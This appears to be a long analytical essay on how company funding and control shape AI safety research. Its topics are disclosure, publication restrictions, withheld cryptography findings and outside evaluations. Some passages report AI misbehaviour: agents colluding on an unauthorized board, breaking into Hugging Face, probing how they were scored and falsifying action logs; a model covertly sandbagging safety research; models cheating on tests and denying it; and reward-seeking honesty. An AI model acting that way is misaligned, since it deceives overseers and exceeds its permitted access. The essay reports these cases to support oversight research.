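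This reply is plausible but too convenient if it treats both silence and candor as proof of self-interest. It would be more useful to ask how much a disclosure costs the company. The export directive that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline shows that a reputation for danger can be very expensive. Still, warning that terrorists might misuse a model costs a company less than publishing evidence that the model has already harmed customers, who could sue. The tobacco comparison therefore fits the evidence about harm to ordinary users better than research on catastrophic risk, where AI companies have been much more open than cigarette makers were.

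### Undisclosed interests

Readers can allow for a researcher's ties to a company only if they know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than 1,000 people on Meta's research website who had received grants or fellowships from the company. In OpenAlex, a publication database, they found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook as a funder. The gap suggests that many recipients do not mention the money, but it cannot be used to calculate a rate of non-disclosure because one figure counts people and the other counts papers. Some grants may have produced no paper, some recipients will have written several, and the database probably misses some acknowledgments. Papers whose authors named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests are firmer evidence.

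*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four were company co-founders, including Fei-Fei Li of World Labs and Ion Stoica of Databricks and Anyscale.

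A note added to the article in October 2024 says that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving only their personal views. Casper and colleagues rightly consider this inadequate, because a legislator who reads the note still does not know which companies are involved. They go too far when they call the ties "conveniently hidden," because they offer no evidence of a motive and some of these jobs were public knowledge. The ties also do not make the article's argument wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. But people with no financial stake can also want strong evidence before a government acts.

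Philanthropic funders deserve the same scrutiny as commercial ones, because Holman and Bruner's simulation doesn't require the funder to sell a product. A foundation convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe might support researchers whose methods tend to find signs of one, and those researchers would then train more of the next generation. A foundation that thought such fears absurd could push the field the other way.

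Charitable money may also come from people with interests in the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Google once dismissed criticism from a nonprofit, the Campaign for Accountability, because Oracle had funded it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues name two charitable funders of their own, Templeton World Charities and the Knight Foundation. A foundation usually has less to lose than a company from an unwelcome result, but it may be just as attached to an idea.

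### Disclosure, registration and pooled funding

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors about past funding and special access to data as well as current payments, and to punish those who conceal them. Some scientists object that a claim should be judged on the evidence, whoever makes it, which is Merton's norm of universalism. That works for an expert who can inspect the data, but a legislator who can't has good reason to ask who funded the research.

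Disclosure does not prevent industrial selection. The field would still have drifted if the cardiologists had declared every payment, because the bias came from which methods got funded. Disclosure would help public agencies, which can discount company-funded work only if they know which work that is. Abdalla and Abdalla would go further and cut most financial ties between companies and academics. But they concede that critical research is nearly impossible without access to the companies' systems, so a complete separation could leave AI safety researchers with little to study.

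Registering studies in advance deals with missing results. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require this for clinical trials, and Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship on reported results was smaller afterwards. Other rules and habits changed at about the same time, so registration may not explain the whole reduction. Registration is also an incomplete remedy, because only a quarter of registered trials report their results.

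A company can get around registration by running a study privately and registering it only if it likes the result. Researchers can also depart from their registered plans, and one of the Meta election studies disclosed about three dozen departures. For AI safety, a useful register would have to list every major test that a developer planned to run on a model before release, including those it later abandoned. Deciding what counts as a test would be hard, since developers try out their models constantly. But even a list without results would let outsiders ask what happened to a particular test, which they cannot do now.

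Pooled funding most directly addresses the cause of industrial selection, because companies would pay into a common fund and could no longer choose individual researchers. Mohamed Abdalla has proposed a central body to manage industry money for elite universities. He told Williams that it could be done but he was not optimistic, because many senior computer scientists have close ties to the industry and the first university to refuse direct funding would lose money.

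Pooling company money is not enough to prevent bias. The Council for Tobacco Research did this and had distinguished scientific advisers, but the industry kept control of the grants. A fund for AI safety would need a board that the companies could not appoint or dismiss. It should also avoid choosing applicants on productivity alone, since the most productive may owe their output to earlier company grants. It could instead screen proposals for quality and then draw lots among the good ones, an approach that Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto think worth exploring.

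Even an independent fund could not give researchers access to a closed model or a company's records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that independent boards, rather than companies, decide who may study sensitive platform data, and that researchers work with the data in secure facilities. The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the basis for compulsory access to such data, although it is not yet clear how well this will work.

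## What insiders and company documents show about withheld research

Even with access to a company's data, outsiders would not see the papers that its researchers wrote but its managers blocked. The public knows about such papers mostly through current and former employees, and through emails and memos that journalists obtained. The best-known cases involve Google and OpenAI.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

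In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, who said the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Scientists also needed several approvals to publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary.

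Some of the papers that DeepMind delayed or blocked contained techniques that competitors could use. Others found that Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, was weaker than rival models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers also blocked some papers that revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, because publishing them might look hostile. One of those companies was OpenAI, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

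Keeping a technique secret is ordinary business practice. Withholding unfavorable comparisons matters more for safety, because customers and regulators need to know where a model is weak. Ziman thought that the effects of social interests on science mostly cancel out. Competing AI companies could provide that balance by publishing papers about one another's flaws, but they will not do so if each thinks it too hostile to criticize the others.

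DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and that its new policies would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. Berkowitz, in *Shifting Tides*, also relays in its defense that researchers learn early which work they can publish and that the laboratory still produces hundreds of papers a year. None of this contradicts the scientists, since a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that would embarrass it. But the claim about Gemini's weaknesses came from three former employees, who may have left because they disliked the company's new direction.

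DeepMind's six-month embargo is twice as long as the longest delay Novartis could impose at Berkeley, but about a fifth of the life scientists in David Blumenthal's survey had delayed a publication for more than six months at least once. The embargo's length is therefore less unusual than the fact that a DeepMind researcher needs a manager's consent to publish sooner, since a professor who delays a paper can usually change her mind.

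The thesis of asymmetrical convergence predicts new rules like these once openness begins to help competitors, but the rules may have made hiring harder. Nolan cites figures from the data company Zeki Data on research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind's share of them was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. However, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also keep many of their methods secret. Cash offers and shares in companies that were about to go public probably explain more of the losses.

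DeepMind also tried to stop knowledge from leaving with its staff. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that kept some people from joining rivals for months and gave some senior researchers a full year of paid leave. Gibbons and colleagues had expected results to spread as researchers moved on to new problems, but such contracts slow that too. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that other companies now keep private some research they might once have shared.

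### Google's review of sensitive topics

Google restricted its researchers well before ChatGPT started the current race. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics there, left the company after a dispute about a paper that she and several colleagues had submitted to a conference. Google had asked her to withdraw it. According to Fortune (2020), the paper drew attention to racial bias in large language models, one of which Google was already using to produce some of its search results.

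Jeff Dean, a senior Google executive, told staff that the paper fell below the company's standard because "it ignored too much relevant research," including work on reducing some of the problems it described. Gebru called the review opaque and irregular. Both could be right, since a flawed paper can go through an unfair review. But the conference had its own referees, who could have rejected the paper for ignoring earlier work. By asking for its withdrawal, Google substituted its judgment for theirs on a technology in which it had an interest.

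The dispute doesn't clearly show whether Google punished Gebru for a finding, because she had also sent colleagues an email suggesting that they think about how to put pressure on the company from outside. Platformer published the text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, whose title attributes her departure to the email rather than the paper.

Later that month, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed a more general practice. Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, which asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up subjects such as face analysis. In at least three cases, the company had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Insurance Journal's reprint of the story, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research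 on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), gives the full list, which includes the oil industry, China, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

Shortly before publication, a senior Google manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone." The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

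This is better evidence of commercial influence than the Gebru dispute, because the request concerned the paper's tone and not its quality. Lawyers may have good reasons to read a paper on location data, but public relations staff have no special knowledge of whether Google's services are biased. This kind of influence does not show up in publication counts, because the softened paper is still published.

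### OpenAI's economic research

The dispute at OpenAI was about research on jobs and the economy, which is safety research only in the broad sense that losing work to AI is a harm. In December 2025 Wired reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing unfavorable findings. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, four sources told Wired that at least two members of the economic research team had left out of frustration. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. His farewell message, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

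Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a message to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI also brings AI into the world, it had to take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions as well as publish research. A spokesman denied that the company suppressed findings and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. OpenAI also brings in university economists part-time to lead their own work.

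Kwon's message is compatible with both accounts. Asking for solutions sounds constructive, but an AI company may have no solution to mass job losses, and the policy could then delay a forecast of them indefinitely. The chain of command gives the critics some support. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose department has an obvious interest in good news. Still, the case against OpenAI is weaker than the one against DeepMind, because the complaints were about the team's purpose and its growing caution, not about a particular paper that managers had stopped.

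Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, was more sympathetic to the company when he left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he expressed gratitude and took pride in his teams' work, which included the company's first system cards. But he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and people reviewed its output from so many angles. A company can therefore restrict research without wanting to hide any particular result, because outsiders may read every employee's paper as an official position.

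### How far to trust the testimony

Researchers whose papers are blocked in internal review have more reason to talk to a journalist than those whose papers are approved, so their accounts cannot show how often managers block research. The Financial Times could probably have found seven frustrated scientists whether DeepMind blocked one paper in three or one in a hundred. Researchers may also stay silent to protect their jobs or keep the goodwill of former colleagues, so testimony may miss cases as well as exaggerate them.

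The number of articles makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The accounts of DeepMind's embargo all come from one Financial Times report, and the accounts of the departures from OpenAI's economic team all come from one Wired report.

Readers cannot judge the motives of anonymous sources. Even a sincere researcher may mistake a fair rejection for censorship, and managers may censor work while sincerely believing they are controlling its quality. A named source such as Cunningham is easier to assess. He now works at METR, according to its staff page *Tom Cunningham*, so he did not join a rival AI developer that would profit from the story. However, he may have chosen an outside evaluator because he already distrusted the companies.

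Internal documents are usually more reliable than recollections. The note about a "positive tone" is the strongest single piece of evidence in these cases because the manager wrote it to instruct the authors, not to persuade the public. But documents seldom show whether the research was sound. Ziman's theory predicts that managers will block or soften sound papers that could harm the business, and outsiders can't tell whether a paper was sound without reading it.

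### Findings that companies published against their own interest

AI companies also publish results that embarrass them, so they do not simply suppress unfavorable findings. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research. The next month Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, so good behavior learned in one setting may not carry over to another. Both admissions are serious, because a model that covertly does poor safety research is a bad tool for making later models safe, and companies rely on alignment training to make their products behave well.

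In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI had already reported that a model built for long tasks failed during staff trials in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This admission probably did the company less harm than the one in November, because OpenAI could announce the problem together with a response and present the episode as support for its policy of releasing models in stages and learning from their use.

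Companies have also published results that favored a competitor. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. The reluctance to expose rivals' flaws that former DeepMind staff described is therefore not universal, though it is easier to overcome when the rival has agreed to the test.

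How much a disclosure hurts a company's business depends partly on whether it singles out that company. If Gemini does worse than GPT-4 in a comparison, Google may lose customers to OpenAI. If alignment training generalizes poorly, every developer that uses it has the same problem, so Anthropic can admit it without necessarily losing customers. OpenAI's November report is stronger evidence of candor because it concerned OpenAI's own model.

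### The cryptography findings of 2026

Companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold research, because others could use it to do harm. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. The models' developers published some of these findings and restricted others.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On November 30, Anthropic published further results on lattice cryptography, a leading approach to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026)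 judged that the main new attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use today.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly."

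Outsiders had found it hard to guess that such results existed. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were holding back dangerous results, and gave a reason to doubt that they had any breakthroughs in encryption. A week later, the two companies confirmed that they were withholding findings.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer between AI companies and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects and breaks codes for the US government. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their work was advancing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research.

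On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. Reuters then reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped. It said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November, according to the summary in Faisal (2026), *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied.

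The joint statement did not mention a pause, although anonymous sources said both companies had slowed their own research. It even cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The restrictions may go further. The NSA is considering limits on AI-powered cryptography work, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Researchers might need security clearances, and the NSA would see significant findings first, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). The proposals would also limit ordinary commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses with AI.

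### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but she objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and so may profit from demand for more cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

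The joint statement partly supports her, because if researchers at two companies found weaknesses separately, others could probably find them too. The officials' best reply is that a thief can copy a finished attack much more easily than invent one, so a pause reduces what there is to steal. This would justify a short pause while people replace the vulnerable systems. It is a weaker argument for a long pause, during which other countries could catch up and defenders would learn nothing new.

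Secrecy also makes organized skepticism harder. Four days after Anthropic published its lattice results, Goldwasser could explain which systems they threatened, but she could only repeat the authorities' assessment that the restricted findings posed no immediate and widespread threat.

### Telling commercial secrecy from protective secrecy

Any company can say that a paper is too dangerous to publish, so its stated reason proves little. Some of its conduct is more informative:

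| Question | DeepMind's publication rules | Restricted cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The company's own managers | The companies, in close consultation with the US government |
| Do rivals and regulators learn of the problem? | The rules aim to keep useful techniques from rivals | The companies told the government, and two rivals issued a joint warning |
| Does the delay end? | After six months for some papers, never for others | The companies have given no date for publication |
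| Do unflattering but harmless results appear? | Former staff said that managers held back poor results for Gemini | Anthropic published harmless attacks, but these made its models look capable |

The motive is less likely to be purely commercial if an agency with no product to sell takes part in the decision. But the agency may have its own interests. The NSA, for example, could want to see a weakness first so that it can use it. VandeHei also reports that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models without telling the public why. Government reviewers can overrule a company, unlike outside readers of system cards, but nobody outside can judge whether the reviewers were right.

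Telling competitors is stronger evidence of a protective motive, because a trade secret loses its value once they know it. On December 2, eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, jointly urged organizations to replace vulnerable encryption. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, another of the eight, as saying that his company had received a briefing but could not yet give all the details. This means that Anthropic and OpenAI gave others enough warning to act on, though not necessarily that they gave each other their methods. A company that finds a flaw in a rival's AI model could likewise tell the rival first and publish after the repair. Blocking the paper to avoid looking hostile does not protect the model's users.

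How a publication delay ends can also reveal its purpose. A fixed six-month embargo suits a business because a new technique loses commercial value as competitors catch up. A weakness in encryption, however, stays dangerous until people stop using that encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027, and the rest of the internet may take longer. If the two companies still refuse to publish when hardly anyone uses the old methods, danger will no longer be a good explanation.

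The most useful test is whether a company publishes results that are unflattering but harmless. A comparison in which Gemini loses to GPT-4 is of little use to an attacker, so a company can hardly claim to protect the public by withholding it. OpenAI's November report and Anthropic's remark about alignment training pass this test, but outsiders cannot know how many similar results stayed private. A company could show an outside examiner a list of the papers it had blocked, with a reason for each. The examiner could then check whether most of them reported poor test scores, without seeing the details of any attack.

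## What outside checks on AI companies have found

Many of the people who now check AI companies need the company's consent, as would an examiner who wanted to read papers a company had blocked. Merton's norm of organized skepticism requires examiners who are free to reject a claim. In AI safety, examiners also need evidence, and the company making the claim often holds it.

### The Transparency Index

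Outsiders can check companies without their consent by grading what they tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

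In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI got a point for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can block it. It got no point for public datasets because it did not name any. A company gets points for disclosing its practices, whether they are good or bad, and gets none for a good practice it doesn't disclose.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

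The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall since then is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) acknowledges that the indicators changed between the two editions. The index also added four companies with low scores (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). The published figures imply that the other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers may account for about half of the fall. Every company in the 2024 edition also submitted its own report, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information for six of the 13. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

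Still, some of the decline is real. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it stopped doing so in 2025, although it still had one of the highest scores.

A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let others run the model, may still disclose little else. The two most transparent companies with open weights, IBM and AI21 Labs, had transparency scores averaging 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average for companies that keep their weights closed. The weights don't show what data the developer used or which risks it tested for.

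Most of the companies published some tests of what their models can do and how dangerous they are. They often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory. The index can show that a company published a safety test, but not whether the test was any good.

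The researchers who grade companies also move between universities and industry. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and another team member independently reviewed his contributions.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

Outsiders usually need access inside a company to find out what it has not disclosed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved.

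METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on a message board that nobody had authorized. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. Some also worked out how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications.

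These findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, and the company deserves some credit for letting outsiders publish them. The three investigators first had two days at OpenAI and about 285 transcripts, which the company had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and eventually shared a much larger set of transcripts, covering most of the agents that had used the message board. METR says the later visits greatly deepened its understanding, so a report based only on the first two days would have been much weaker.

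The scope was narrower than METR wanted. On July 28, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should ask after such an incident. The next day, it and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which left out three topics on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix them, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

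OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It ran to 37 pages and the outside analysis to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions the work of METR and Redwood, and says the company also engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication and had no mandate to check it, though a reader could easily conclude that METR had confirmed it.

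METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Many of the transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze what the agents had done. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the incident. METR warned that its AI assistants had much worse judgment than human researchers and that their work was hard to check.

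OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The public report was limited to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while a private version for the company had more than 100. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, though it could have refused, unlike the Google researchers whose manager told them to strike a positive tone.

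METR acknowledged that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had influenced its judgment while it drafted the report and agreed redactions. It stood by its conclusions. The concern is still troubling, because an investigator who worries about being invited back has a reason to be lenient. Merton's fellow experts had no such reason, since they could read a published paper without asking permission.

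The terms were still better than before. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes, its nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval for the whole post.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Outsiders need much less help from a company to test a model it has already released. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a start-up that sells AI security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new models and promises to publish every result.

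One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Developers would be unlikely to volunteer figures like the last two. Customers can use the results to choose between products, and such comparisons also provide some of the rivalry that Ziman hoped would cancel out each company's interests.

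A low rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about how models behave on extraordinary ones. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident usually began looking for cheats because their tasks could not be done honestly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. These results do not conflict with Gray Swan's, which came from different models and tasks, but they show that a single number for honesty can be misleading.

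Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This is sensible, because training on Chatbot Arena's questions is one way developers could learn to please its voters. But readers cannot check whether Gray Swan's questions are fair, so they have to trust Gray Swan much as they would otherwise have to trust the developer.

Gray Swan has interests of its own. Zico Kolter, a co-founder, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has led the board's safety committee. The tracker's change log also lists results for an Nvidia model under the name Cygnet, Gray Swan's own line of safety products, and mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark. There is no evidence that any of this affected the scores. However, OpenAI's models took the top places on the cheating benchmark, and having someone with no such ties repeat it would best address any suspicion of bias.

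### The study by Apollo Research and OpenAI

Answering some questions requires access that no customer has. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, published a paper with OpenAI on whether training teaches a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. Such a model behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by giving copies of a model different false beliefs.

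Researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
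|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty thus depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted, which suggests that a model can pass a safety test by guessing what the grader hopes to see. Collaboration with OpenAI made this finding possible, because only OpenAI has the intermediate versions of o3, and one of its employees did most of the training for the study.

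For the same reason, outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment. They can try the method on open models, as Højmark and colleagues did themselves. The average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in a version that Redwood had trained to cheat. On a second open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the method needed extensive adjustment before it worked reliably. The versions tested had not been through safety training, so OpenAI could publish the result without admitting that a product on sale had the same fault. The study is therefore good evidence that a company will let outsiders help expose a general problem, but weaker evidence about what would happen if they found a problem in a new flagship model shortly before its launch.

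The three checks differ most in what the company under examination controls:

| | METR's investigation | Gray Swan's tracker | Apollo and OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | METR, with about $400,000 of free model use from OpenAI | Gray Swan, which sells security products | Both organizations supplied staff |
| Who granted access? | OpenAI, for selected records over six days | Developers, by releasing their models | OpenAI, which held the models and did most of the training |
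| Who could publish? | METR, after OpenAI had removed non-public information | Gray Swan | The two sides together, as co-authors |

Gray Swan had the most freedom but the least access. Apollo had access to a model's training but shared authorship with the company that owned the model.

### Who pays the examiners

Outside evaluators that refuse money from AI companies need other funding. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the first part of 2026, so an evaluator can now grow large without charging the companies it examines. But much of the private money for AI safety comes from people who became rich through AI. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, gives unusually clear figures in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions, and none came from the companies themselves.

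An employee giving away shares differs from a company buying a favorable report, and some of these donors may want their employers watched closely. Still, a damaging report on Anthropic could reduce the wealth of the people who supply a third of Transluce's income. Transluce publishes the percentages so that readers can take this into account.

Critics also say that evaluators share a worldview. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on AI catastrophe. Holman and Bruner's simulation raises this possibility for charitable funders. The best protection is to have several examiners with different backers. A government body such as the UK institute does not need donations from AI employees, though it does need ministers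 to keep funding it.

### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath benchmark shows the risk of readers not knowing who paid for research. Epoch AI, which also compiles the list of notable models, released this set of new, very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024. Mathematicians had written the problems, and the best models at the time could solve fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support only after that announcement.

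OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

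A company can gain from seeing a test even if it keeps such a promise. It can use the problems to choose between versions of a model or to decide which skills need more work, and the model's score will then rise faster than its general ability. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it differed from the version OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier set of problems.

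Epoch then publicly explained the arrangement. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. For a later, harder set of about 50 problems, which OpenAI also funded, Epoch withheld 20. Epoch promised to tell future contributors from the start about funding and access, and it publishes its own test results.

If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on equally difficult ones withheld from the developer, the developer's access has probably helped. In January 2026 Epoch reported the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved ten of the 20 withheld problems in the harder set but only five of the 28 others it was tested on. So few problems could reveal only a large effect, and the withheld ones may have been easier, but outsiders no longer had to rely on a verbal promise.

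The scandal over FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was minor, but the same terms would be worse for a safety benchmark. If a developer paid for a test of whether models deceive people, saw most of the questions and barred the test's makers from saying so, readers would not know to discount a perfect score.

### Rerunning academic experiments

University research can fail outside checks as well. Conference papers are better documented than they used to be, but others still cannot always reproduce the results. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues tried to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies. They gave up on eight because they could not get the necessary data or hardware. They fully reproduced six of the other 22 and partly reproduced five.

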